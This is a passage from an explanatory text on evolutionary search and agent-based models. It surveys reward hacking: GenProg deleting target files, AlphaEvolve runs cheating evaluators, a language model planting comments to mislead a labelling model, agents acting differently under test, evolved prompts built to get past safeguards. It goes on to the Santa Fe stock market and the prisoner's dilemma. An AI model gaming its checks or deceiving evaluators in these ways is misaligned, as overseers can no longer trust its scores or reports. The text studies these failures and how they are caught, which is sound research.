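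Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and his first attempt to fix the scoring failed. He began by scoring the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that never moved. He then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Some scores rose almost tenfold. When Krcah watched these creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air, so creatures with longer poles still scored higher.

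GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, and its fitness function counts how many tests a candidate passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score measured how closely the output matched a target stored in a file. One candidate deleted the target files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its competitors. A limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

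Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied how neural networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Their agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reassigned these at random in every generation so that agents would have to learn the answer during their lives rather than inherit it. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by eating every second object. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem. The fitness function rewarded eating food and avoiding poison, as intended, and the fault lay in the situations in which the researchers applied it, although Lehman and colleagues class the case as a misspecified fitness function.

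### A wrong score or a faulty simulator

Sims's falling creatures obeyed the laws of physics (a real tower would fall just as fast), but his swimming creatures broke them. The simulator calculated motion in short time steps, using a simple method whose errors build up during fast movement. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and shot through the water.

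In 1997, Robert Feldt found a similar fault when he evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the numbers overflowed and the computer recorded them as zero, so this violent braking counted as the gentlest possible.

A modeller can tell the two kinds of fault apart by asking whether the behaviour would still score well in a correct simulation, as the falling tower would but the braking would not. The answer shows whether to repair the simulation or the score, and what to expect if someone uses the evolved rule. A rule that depends on a bug will usually fail outside the simulator, as Feldt's brakes would on a real aircraft, but a rule that exploits a wrong score will keep working. For example, a real boat following 11111 would bring home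 fish from the closed reef.

Some cases fit both descriptions. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own energy model as both the fitness function and the simulator, so any error in the model was an error in both. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists gave up the collaboration.

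### Stories without a rate

These accounts cannot show how often exploits occur, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and picked the best ones, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between intended and actual selection is the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution, but even if they are right, we still don't know how many experiments go wrong.

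The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), has the same limitation. It contains 26 accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Together, the collections show that exploits arise across many methods and in the work of experienced researchers.

In one account from the sequel, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to play the dungeon game NetHack, using a language model to judge progress. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and the agents scored an unprecedented 40% success rate. They had stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations, which made the monsters on screen change appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. The scoring code counted this as reaching the Oracle. Earlier agents had never found this exploit, and the researchers suspect that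 their method found it because it explored better. If so, a stronger search may still exploit a scoring rule that weaker ones did not.

### When a language model writes the variations

In many newer systems, a language model replaces random mutation. It reads a program that scored well and writes a changed version, and the usual cycle of scoring and selection follows. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-known example. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function.

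This greatly widens the range of possible exploits. A string of five digits can never falsify a catch record, but a program can do almost anything its programming language allows. The changes are also informed guesses, so exploits that require several coordinated steps become possible. One AlphaEvolve user found that a program had defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant.

That user took part in a study by Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, in which 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The mathematicians made real discoveries and published several papers, but one said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was frequently cheating. Bäuerle and colleagues call such exploits a frequent failure pattern, though they do not report what share of the runs contained one.

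Some of these exploits come from shortcuts in checking. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner report that AlphaEvolve found exploits when its evaluator checked a condition only at separate points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. For example, a program can test whether a function stays positive at only finitely many values, so a candidate may pass while dipping below zero between them. They also saw exploits when the evaluator relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. They regard the choice of verifier as critical to the quality of the results.

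Google researchers had similar trouble when they used AlphaEvolve for safety work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal signals to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 probe designs and closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe.

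But part of the apparent progress was luck. The same design's performance varies with the random numbers that set its starting point, and the researchers believe a large early improvement came from selecting lucky runs. The evolved probes' scores improved less on test data than during the search. Averaging over several random starts reduced the problem.

To test their defences, Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to write prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some of the evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the score counted a missing response as a successful attack. Changing the score to count missing responses as failures reduced the problem. They say such surprises were common. They advise starting with small runs and tracking other measures that the search does not optimise, because a gap between those measures and the score is a warning. In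 the fishery, the number of hauls on the reef would be such a measure.

Methods other than evolution also produce exploits. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. A language model proposed strategies without being told to look for loopholes, and a simulator scored the outcomes. The researchers compared reinforcement learning, which changes the model, with an evolutionary search in which a fixed model recombines and varies a population of candidates.

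In the systems based on real regulations, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes and the evolutionary search 53%. In the 40 invented systems, the evolutionary search did about as well or better, but many of its strategies were less feasible and some relied on invented details of the rules. Language models acted as both simulator and judge, so the percentages describe these simulations, not real institutions. Still, the results show that optimizing for a score is enough to produce loophole-seeking strategies with either method.

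### Patching the score

Most researchers respond to an exploit by changing the score. This worked immediately for Sims. GenProg's users needed several rounds of changes, Krcah's repair led to a new exploit, and Punch's collaborators gave up after one correction.

A patch can fail if it blocks only the most visible form of an exploit and leaves its advantage in place. Suppose the fishery's designer notices a suspicious catch of 28 tonnes and rejects everything above 25. That eliminates rule 11111, but rule 11110, with six hauls on the reef, lands 24 tonnes and still beats the best legal catch of 21. Excluding reef fish from the score removes the advantage of every poaching rule, but the designer has to know that the reef is the problem and needs a record of where each haul took place.

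Liu and colleagues tested patching on a larger scale. After each round, their system wrote a rule against every successful exploit and added it to the rules the model had to follow. They ran five of the simulated systems for 100 rounds instead of the usual 10. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Many patches described how an exploit looked, and later strategies obeyed the wording while using the same mechanism. Heavier penalties mainly delayed the first exploit. A language model wrote the patches, so experienced human rule-makers might do better, but they would also have to describe a mechanism after seeing only one example.

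Some gaps are easy to close once found. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) concerns rules for deciding what a language model should drop from its working memory when space runs short. Two evolved rules dropped nothing, because the evaluator never checked how much they kept. The researchers added that check, corrected both rules and reran the tests.

Another exploit in the same project changed code that was supposed to stay fixed. OpenEvolve, the open-source framework the researchers used, did not enforce this restriction, and its default instructions to the language model did not mention it. The check on memory use could not have caught the exploit because it measured only the size of the output. The researchers discarded the high-scoring program and reported an earlier one.

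### Reviewing the score before the run

A large AlphaEvolve experiment can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so it is best to find loopholes before starting. The system that Bäuerle and colleagues studied includes a critique agent, a language model that checks the planned experiment for weaknesses. Its instructions list patterns that had led to exploits in earlier work. Users can also test the evaluation function on a small scale and look at pictures of the results before starting a full run.

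Bäuerle and colleagues, who helped to build the system, report that the critique agent was effective at catching common exploits, but exploits still emerged regularly during the runs. This would be expected, since a review based on known patterns is of little help in catching new kinds of exploit. Bäuerle and colleagues also acknowledge that they have limited evidence for how well such tools work, and they did not compare experiments with and without the review.

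The mathematicians repeatedly did a short run, looked at the result and changed the score before they let an experiment run for several days. Many of them were still working out what they wanted. One asked for the best score "that has no violations", a condition that a user may think to state only after seeing a violation. The short runs were therefore partly a way for the mathematicians to find out what their objective was, which they could not have done by reviewing the original score.

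### Removing exploits from the parent pool

An exploit does more damage if it becomes a parent. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tried to prevent this with Vesper, a system in which language-model agents write and test programs. Vesper keeps five separate populations of at most five programs each. It takes 70% of parents from the top fifth of a population, which is a single program when the population is full. If that program is an exploit, it becomes the parent of about 70% of new programs in that population. It can also spread, because Vesper periodically copies the best programs to neighbouring populations.

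Vesper therefore has a second agent read each program after scoring and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested the system on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634.

The checker flagged 7.8% of the programs written by a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in one version of the experiment and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of those written by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Without the checker, the stronger model's programs reached scores above 10 billion, while the weaker model's stayed in the plausible range. These results support the conclusion that the stronger model produced more exploits, but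 two models on one task, with two runs per setting, are too few to establish a trend.

The benefit to the search is less clear. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the check helped the stronger model, but the best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without it. In the version with the database, the score was slightly lower with the check (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). For the unchecked runs, they discarded all scores above 3 afterwards. Exploits in the parent pool did not visibly harm the final result here, perhaps because the stronger model can match AlphaEvolve's result after about a tenth of the computing budget. The check also uses part of that budget, and the weaker model did worse with it in both versions.

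A cut-off at 3 works only when somebody already knows roughly what a good answer looks like, and it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7. A checker that reads the program could catch that exploit. But Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many exploits their checker missed or how many sound programs it rejected, so the share it flagged does not measure its accuracy.

Such a checker can also be misled by what it reads. Dharna and colleagues describe a system by Pourcel and colleagues that evolved a collection of programming puzzles to cover as many combinations of skills as possible. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began to put comments at the top of simple programs saying that they needed advanced skills. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the collection appeared to fill with varied puzzles.

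Pourcel and colleagues solved this by showing the labeller only the code. In the fishery, this would mean judging a boat by its position log rather than its skipper's report. Even a record of behaviour can mislead. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that evolved to behave differently when they were being tested.

Asking a model to check its own work works even less well. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model that had found the loopholes flagged only 37% of them as exploitative when asked. It was better at flagging strategies that raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, and often missed strategies that relied on ambiguous procedures or interactions between rules.

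### Letting the evaluator evolve

If the evaluator never changes, agents can exploit any weakness in it for as long as the search runs. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore evolves the evaluators along with the agents. It divides the search into periods. Within each period, one unchanging evaluator scores all the agents while challengers to it evolve in parallel. At the end of the period, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a paper. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

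The fixed examples limit how far the evaluators can drift. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on those examples, and suppose that each estimate of Q is off by at most η. If the evaluator with the highest estimate wins, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If estimates are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 4 points less accurate than its predecessor. This guarantee covers only the fixed examples, not other kinds of work.

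In one experiment, some agents wrote scientific papers and others reviewed them. A reviewer from an ordinary search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, a weakness that writing agents could exploit. Each time a reviewer was replaced, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded the next reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of AI-written papers and 32% of the papers in the human dataset.

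This removed the difference, but the new reviewer was also too strict with human-written papers, since humans had accepted half of the papers in that dataset. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer had. The method also treats every accepted AI-written paper as a mistake, although some may have deserved acceptance.

Evolving a code reviewer alongside the programming agent helped on programming tasks, where tests can confirm the result. The best agent solved 82.1% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. But only the top reviewer rejected most of the faulty code.

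Paper writing has no such test. The evolved writers raised their acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, but four automated reviewers decided which papers to accept, and no human reviewed them. The papers may have improved, or the writers may have become better at satisfying automated reviewers. Either change would raise the acceptance rate. Wang and colleagues warn that agents and evaluators that adapt to each other can settle on shared blind spots.

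## Why can their behaviour not be worked out in advance?

The fishery's program specifies an encoding, a fitness function and a mutation rate, but not where the boats will fish in season 60. That depends on which strings the algorithm copies in season 50, which digits flip in season 51, and so on.

Some of the steps also depend on chance. In the converged fleet, where about one copy in 100 mutates into a reef rule, a generation of twenty boats has about an 82% chance of containing no new poacher. After five generations, 0.82⁵ or 37% of runs have still not had one, and after ten generations 14% have not. The same code with the same settings produces early poaching in some runs and none in others. It determines a distribution of outcomes over many runs. (A computer derives its random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always reproduces the same run. But the way to find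 out what a seed leads to is to run it.)

In principle, a modeller could calculate the whole distribution, because the rules for selection, crossover and mutation determine the probability of each fleet that could follow any given one. But even in a toy example with twenty boats and 32 possible rules, there are about 78 trillion different fleets, even ignoring which boat carries which rule. The calculation needs the probability of moving from each of these to every other, and the size of the fish stock multiplies the number of cases again.

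### Is there a shortcut?

No method can read every program and deduce what it will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs. If a program runs for a fixed number of steps, anyone can find the result by running it, but complexity theorists have proved that no method can predict the results of all such programs in far fewer steps.

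These theorems are about programs in general, so they don't show that the fishery or any other particular simulation lacks a shortcut. Arifovic's market has one, since a few lines of algebra give the equilibrium price at which the version with election settled. But it took simulations to show that this version settles and that the basic version keeps fluctuating.

The theorems don't rule out testing either. A simulation with a fixed number of seasons always ends, so a modeller can run it a thousand times and count the collapses, although how many runs are enough is a separate question. A modeller can also prove some things without running the simulation. No string encodes more than seven hauls and no area yields more than 4 tonnes per haul, so the twenty boats can never land more than 20 × 7 × 4 = 560 tonnes in a season, whatever strings evolve. Limits like this are often easy to prove, but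 predicting which of the permitted behaviours will appear is much harder.

### A market built to settle an argument

In the late 1980s, the economists Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent expected simulated traders to quickly learn to price shares as standard economic theory predicts. John Holland and the economist Brian Arthur disagreed. As Ehrentreich recounts in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model* (2004), this disagreement led them to start building a simulated market in 1989. Although all four knew the field well, they could not settle what the traders would do by reasoning alone.

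Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, describe a version with 25 traders. Each divides its money between a bond that pays fixed interest and a share whose dividend varies at random around an average. To decide how many shares to hold, a trader forecasts the next period's price plus dividend, using a private stock of 100 rules. Each rule pairs a condition with a forecast, for example:

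- condition: #######1####
- forecast: 0.96 × (current price + dividend) + 0

Each of the twelve positions stands for a statement about the market. A 1 means the statement must be true, a 0 that it must be false, and a # that the rule ignores it. The eighth statement is that the price is above its average over the last ten periods, so this rule means "if the price is above its ten-period average, expect 96% of today's total". Six of the statements are "fundamental" and compare the price with the dividend. Four are "technical" and concern only the trend in past prices. The last two are dummies, one always true and one always false. A position that holds a 1 or a 0 is an active condition.

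A trader uses the rules that match the current market and have been most accurate. Its demand for shares is

demand = (forecast − (1 + r) × price) / (λσ²)

where r is the interest rate, λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance the trader expects around the forecast. The price then adjusts until the traders together want exactly the 25 shares that exist. Suppose that r is 10%, λσ² is 2, and all traders make the same forecast. Each must hold one share, so the price is (forecast − 2)/1.1. A forecast of 90 gives a price of 80. If everyone's forecast rises to 101, the price jumps to 90, although nothing about the dividend has changed.

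The traders in Arthur and colleagues' simulated stock market cannot deduce the right forecast. If they all reasoned identically and knew it, they could calculate the price from expected dividends. When they differ, each must estimate what the others expect, which depends on what the others think everybody else expects, and so on without end. Arthur and colleagues considered the model too complicated to solve mathematically, so they studied it by running it.

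The rules evolve by a fitness formula that Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, sets out as

fitness = C − (ν² + cost × number of active conditions)

Here ν² is a running average of the rule's squared forecast errors, weighted towards recent errors, and C is a constant that keeps the result positive. If each active condition lowers the score by 0.01, a rule with three active conditions needs an average squared error at least 0.03 lower than a rule with none to score as well. That is a small difference in a market where even ideal forecasts have an average squared error of about 4. The score rewards accuracy, although a trader's aim is presumably profit. Arthur and colleagues believed that scoring by profit would lead to similar results, but they had not proved it.

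Each trader has its own genetic algorithm, which runs from time to time. LeBaron, who helped to build the market, writes in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* (2002) that the algorithm replaces the worst 20 of the trader's 100 rules with offspring of the other 80. The time between runs determines how fast the trader learns.

### Two speeds, two markets

Arthur and colleagues compared a slow version of their model, in which a trader's genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, with a fast version, in which it ran every 250. (Ehrentreich's 2002 paper gives the slow interval as 100, but the original paper and his later one give 1,000.) Each experiment lasted 250,000 periods, which allowed about 250 rounds of evolution in the slow version and 1,000 in the fast one. They ran each version 25 times from different random starting points. LeBaron explains that nobody can prove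 that one long run of such a model would show the same pattern as many separate runs, so researchers have to summarise results over many starts.

Marimon and Sargent were right when the traders learned slowly. The price settled close to its theoretical value, the traders did little business, and the technical conditions in their rules dwindled. When the traders learned fast, they continued to disagree and traded about three times as much. The market went through temporary bubbles and crashes. The number of technical conditions rose for about 150,000 periods and then held steady. In a few informal runs of a million periods, it had still not begun to fall.

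Some measures barely differed between the two markets. The standard deviation of returns was 2.1002 in the slow market and 2.1007 in the fast one, so anyone who monitored only this figure would have thought the markets identical. However, the fast market had a different trading volume and more extreme price changes.

Arthur and colleagues attribute the bubbles to rules that reinforce one another. If several traders happen to hold rules that forecast a further rise whenever the price has been rising, their buying pushes the price up, the forecasts come true, and the rules gain fitness. In the slow market, most traders stay close to the theoretical forecast, and their trades correct the price before such a group can grow. In some early experiments, the researchers froze the rules of successful traders and put those traders back into the market much later. These traders did worse than average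 because the market had changed.

The two versions also differed in how often crossover occurred and how quickly old errors stopped counting, but Arthur and colleagues later found that changing only the interval between runs of the algorithm gave much the same results. Joshi and Bedau (1998), in *An Explanation of Generic Behavior in an Evolving Financial Market*, then varied only this interval, over a much wider range. Prices were most volatile at intervals of about 100 to 1,000 periods, calmer at 1,000 to 10,000, and very stable when the algorithm either never ran or ran in every period. When it ran in every period, it kept replacing the same worst 5% of rules, while the rules traders used hardly changed. A modeller who tested only the two extremes would conclude that learning speed made no difference.

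### A drift in the mutation step

The rise in technical conditions became the market's best-known result, but much of it came from a mistake in the mutation step. When mutation selected a 1 or a 0, it changed it to a # with probability two-thirds and to the other digit with probability one-third. When it selected a #, it was equally likely to change it to a 1, change it to a 0 or leave it as a #. LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer (1999) published these probabilities in *Time series properties of an artificial stock market* and, according to Ehrentreich, stated that they would leave the number of active conditions unchanged on average.

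A short calculation shows otherwise. Let P be the share of positions that are active. One third of the active positions stay active, and two thirds of the ignored ones become active, so the new share is

P/3 + 2(1 − P)/3 = (2 − P)/3

If every position mutates, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.63, then 0.46, then 0.51. Only a share of one half stays the same, since P = (2 − P)/3 gives P = 1/2. In the actual program, each position of a mutated rule had only a 3% chance of changing, so one round would move a share of 0.10 to 0.116. The share still drifted toward one half, but more slowly, whatever the market did.

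Other parts of the program reduced the share of active conditions, notably the penalty for each condition and a routine that removed conditions from rules that never matched. In Ehrentreich's runs, they kept the share to a few per cent. But faster learning meant more frequent mutation, so the fast market would have had more active conditions even if they had been useless.

Ehrentreich's experiments support this explanation. Even a very high penalty per condition barely reduced the number of active conditions, which is hard to explain if they survived because they improved forecasts. Fundamental conditions became as common as technical ones. The traders also used general rules far more often than specific ones.

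Arthur and colleagues had a safeguard against this sort of mistake. They proposed to infer technical trading if technical conditions became active significantly more often than the two dummy conditions, since drift caused by mutation would raise the activity of both kinds equally. But their graph of technical conditions compares the slow market with the fast one, and drift alone could produce a difference between the two markets.

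They had also tested the program before the main experiments. When they fixed every rule at the theoretical forecast, the market produced the theoretical price, and when they gave the traders a correct price series, the traders learned roughly the right forecasts. Neither test could reveal a drift in the conditions. Later they varied the model's settings and its learning mechanism, found the same two regimes, and concluded that the complex one was not an artefact. Such a check cannot detect an error that is present in every version. Ehrentreich found the error because the source code was available, and he could prove the drift with a few lines of mathematics, without simulation.

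### What the repair left standing

Ehrentreich's replacement makes each mutated position active with probability F, the current share of active conditions in a trader's rules, whatever the position held before. He does this separately for fundamental and technical conditions. The expected share after mutation is F × F + (1 − F) × F = F, so mutation no longer tends to raise or lower it.

With this change, active conditions disappeared from the rules at every learning speed, though a few traders took a very long time to lose them. Theory predicts this outcome, because an ideal forecast needs only the current price and dividend. To check that the traders could still use conditions when they were useful, Ehrentreich gave them a dividend that alternated regularly between two levels. They began to use some of the conditions, and their forecasts were better than those of traders that had none.

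The repair is also biased. Once a trader has no active conditions left, F is zero, and mutation can never bring one back. Ehrentreich suggested a minimum probability to prevent this but left it out of his 2002 experiments, so the complete disappearance of conditions is weaker evidence than it looks. A better test put traders with the old mutation step and traders with the new one into the same market. Both groups earned the same, even after most of the second group had stopped using conditions, so the conditions cannot have contained much useful information. They also did little harm, which helps explain why selection had not removed them. The book *Agent-Based Modeling*, which analyses the same market using results from population genetics, concludes that when selection is weak, evolution does not ensure that only the fittest trading rules survive.

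The turbulence in prices did not disappear with the technical conditions, but it now took much faster learning to produce it. Ehrentreich compared 25 runs of his version at each speed with the published results:

| Version and calling interval | Trading volume | Excess kurtosis (extreme price changes) | Runs with clustered turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,000 periods | 0.36 | 0.07 | 44% |
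| Original, 250 periods | 0.71 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Repaired, 1,000 periods | 0.24 | 0.00 | 20% |
| Repaired, 250 periods | 0.27 | 0.00 | 40% |
| Repaired, 20 periods | 0.88 | 0.05 | 48% |
| Repaired, every period | 1.36 | 9.05 | 100% |

At an interval of 250, the original market was turbulent in every run, while the repaired one was almost as calm as with slow learning. Ehrentreich suggests that the extra conditions did damage indirectly. A rule with more active conditions matches the market less often, so a trader had fewer rules to choose from and often had to use a poor one.

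I would not attribute every difference in the table to the mutation step.

The figures for the original come from its creators' program, and those for the repaired version from Ehrentreich's rewrite. His 2002 paper also reports the same figures for a version with a second change, a check that removes contradictory conditions. Still, he cites a study by Wilpert in which traders without conditions also traded less and produced fewer extreme price changes, which supports the same conclusion.

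Ehrentreich concludes that the market's creators were "almost right, but for the wrong reason". Learning speed does separate a calm market from a turbulent one, but technical conditions are not the cause. The two versions of the market also behave differently at the fastest learning speed, when the algorithm runs in every period. Joshi and Bedau found very stable prices, while Ehrentreich found the most volatile prices of all. Joshi and Bedau's algorithm replaced 5 rules at a time and Ehrentreich's replaced 20, but the programs differed in other ways too, so it is unclear which difference matters.

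### The best speed for one trader

Before the correction, Joshi, Parker and Bedau (2002), in *Financial Markets can be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria*, used the market to find the most profitable learning speed. They gave all traders but one the same calling interval, varied the remaining trader's interval, and ran about six simulations for each combination. The single trader earned most with a longer interval than the others when theirs was below 100 periods, and with a shorter one when theirs was above 100. Using the same interval as everyone else was best only at 100, which is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing alone.

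Joshi and colleagues then gave every trader the same interval and ran 30 simulations at each of twelve intervals. Traders ended up poorer at intervals between 10 and 100 than at intervals between 1,000 and 10,000. Each trader's best choice therefore left all of them earning less. Joshi and colleagues' explanation is that fast learning encourages technical trading, which makes prices noisier and everyone's forecasts worse.

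*A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, a companion paper, reports the same pattern for technical conditions. It uses 45 simulations of each situation, with an interval of 100. That interval was chosen partly because earlier work had found substantial technical trading only at around that speed. A trader with access to technical conditions earned more than one without, whatever the others did, yet all traders earned more when nobody had access.

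The correction undermines the companion paper most. In Ehrentreich's repaired market, technical traders did slightly better only in the early periods, before the price had settled. He concludes that the dilemma does not hold in the long run and probably came from those early periods. Fast learners also gained an advantage only at the start, because they found the right price sooner. After that, their wealth grew at almost the same rate as that of slow learners.

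Ehrentreich says he could replicate the finding about learning speed only in part, which weakens it but does not refute it. He gives no figures for this comparison. Joshi and colleagues focused mainly on the time before a market settles, because real markets keep changing and an early advantage matters more there. They also acknowledged not knowing how far their results depended on the model's settings and structure. Their equilibrium at 100 periods is best read as a result about a single version of one program.

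### A standard that depends on one setting

Suppose an exchange wanted to use such traders and required average trading volume to stay below 0.5 on the table's scale. The original market meets this standard at an interval of 1,000 periods (0.36) but not at 250 (0.71). The repaired market meets it at 250 (0.27) but not at 20 (0.88). Changing only the interval can therefore determine whether the traders comply, as can a small error in the mutation step, even if the fitness formula and the traders' aims stay the same.

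A test result therefore applies only to a particular version of the program with particular settings, and the exchange would need to record both. Traders that pass at two settings may still fail at settings in between, as Joshi and Bedau's finding of stability at the extremes shows. The exchange would also need to be careful about what causes turbulence. Banning technical conditions may not prevent it, although the original explanation suggests that it would. In the repaired market, the traders stopped using those conditions on their own, and prices still became turbulent when learning was fast enough.

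LeBaron thinks the sensitivity to learning speed may be a critical weakness of this whole approach to finance, because nobody knows how fast real traders learn. This is a serious problem for a model meant to describe a real market, but an engineer who installs evolving traders can choose their learning speed and keep it fixed.

But a setting that helps with one requirement may hurt another. In the fishery, a mutation rate of 1% per digit produces a poacher within ten generations in about 86% of runs. Cutting the rate to 0.01% reduces this to about 2%, but the wait for the double flip that takes a boat to the bank then rises from about 500 generations to five million.

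## What changes when the agents adapt to one another?

Until now, a boat's catch has depended only on its own rule and the season. Suppose instead that the bank yields at most 60 tonnes a season, which the boats there share in proportion to their hauls. If all twenty boats follow rule 01011 and make three hauls, each lands 3 tonnes. If the rules of ten boats then mutate to 01000, under which a boat sails to the bank but makes no hauls, the other ten land 6 tonnes each, twice as much as before, although their own rule hasn't changed.

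A better rule may also bring no lasting gain. Suppose again that twenty boats make three hauls each and catch 60 tonnes in total. The first boat to switch to seven hauls lands 60 × 7/64 = 6.6 tonnes, so its rule spreads. Once every boat has switched, each lands 3 tonnes again, and the fleet makes 140 hauls to catch the same 60 tonnes it used to catch in 60.

When agents adapt to one another, they coevolve, so each agent's score depends on other agents that are evolving too. The score measures relative fitness, which is how well an agent does among the current agents. Absolute fitness is performance against something that doesn't change, such as a fixed set of opponents. A rise in relative fitness can mean that the agent improved or that its opponents got worse, and the score alone cannot show which.

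Agents can disturb each other's evolution without knowing that the others exist. In *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems*, Barnes (2021) studied agents that had to cross a river on a grid to fetch a reward and could not perceive or learn about one another. Sharing the grid still made their evolution volatile, because one agent's actions could interfere with another's goal. Barnes reduced the volatility without affecting the agents' fitness by making them act more socially, for example by following tradition, while still giving them no information about one another. The boats at the bank are in a similar position, since they have no sensors but share the same fish.

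### Evolving a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied evolving opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can respond to each other's earlier moves. Axelrod had held two computer tournaments of this repeated game, the second with 62 entries. The simplest strategy, Tit for Tat, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

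Axelrod (1987), in *Evolving New Strategies*, then used a genetic algorithm to look for good strategies. Each move has four possible outcomes, so the last three moves have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. Each strategy is a string with one letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), for every history, plus six letters for three imaginary moves before the game starts. These 70-letter strings can encode 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, strategies.

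Axelrod began with opponents that never changed. He used eight strategies from the second tournament, because results against them predicted 98% of the variation in results against the whole field. In each of 40 runs, a population of 20 random strings evolved for 50 generations, playing games of 151 moves. Most runs produced strategies very similar to Tit for Tat. In 11 runs, however, the median strategy scored at least 450 points, compared with Tit for Tat's 428. These strategies defected on the first move and sometimes the second, and identified the opponent from its reaction. They then exploited one of the eight opponents and established mutual cooperation with most of the others.

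Axelrod did not consider the evolved strategies better than Tit for Tat. They had over-specialised in eight particular opponents, and he thought they would probably not do well against others. If unsuccessful opponents could die out, the strategies would also destroy the basis of their own success, because the opponent they exploited would become rare.

In another ten runs, each strategy played the other 19 members of its own population. Cooperation and average scores fell at first, then began to recover after ten or twenty generations. A simplified calculation shows how selection can lower both. In a population of twenty unconditional cooperators, everyone earns 3 points per move. A single defector earns 5 and reduces the others' average to 54/19, or about 2.8. Defectors outscore cooperators at every step, so defection spreads until everyone earns 1, a third of the original score.

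A single Tit for Tat player among 19 defectors would lose the first move of every game and score 150 points per game, while the defectors would average 151.2. Two such players would score 453 against each other, raising their average to (453 + 18 × 150)/19 ≈ 166. The defectors would still average about 151, so reciprocity can spread. Axelrod's random populations were more varied than this, but he explains the recovery in the same way.

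A recovery in scores doesn't guarantee good conduct. In *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hourigan and Eck also saw cooperation evolve from a random start. But "niceness", Axelrod's term for never being the first to defect, was unstable in their model. Agents could therefore break a standard that forbids defecting first, even in a population that mostly cooperates.

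### Cycles and lost contact

Coevolution can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If everyone plays rock, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. A fishery model could do the same if its boats had sensors and each followed one of three rules. Searchers look for fish. Followers trail searchers and share their finds without the effort of looking, so followers beat searchers. Decoys sail false courses that lead followers to empty water, so decoys beat followers. But the false courses waste time, so searchers beat decoys. A fleet of searchers therefore gives way to followers, then to decoys, then to searchers again, even though each new fleet beats the one before it.

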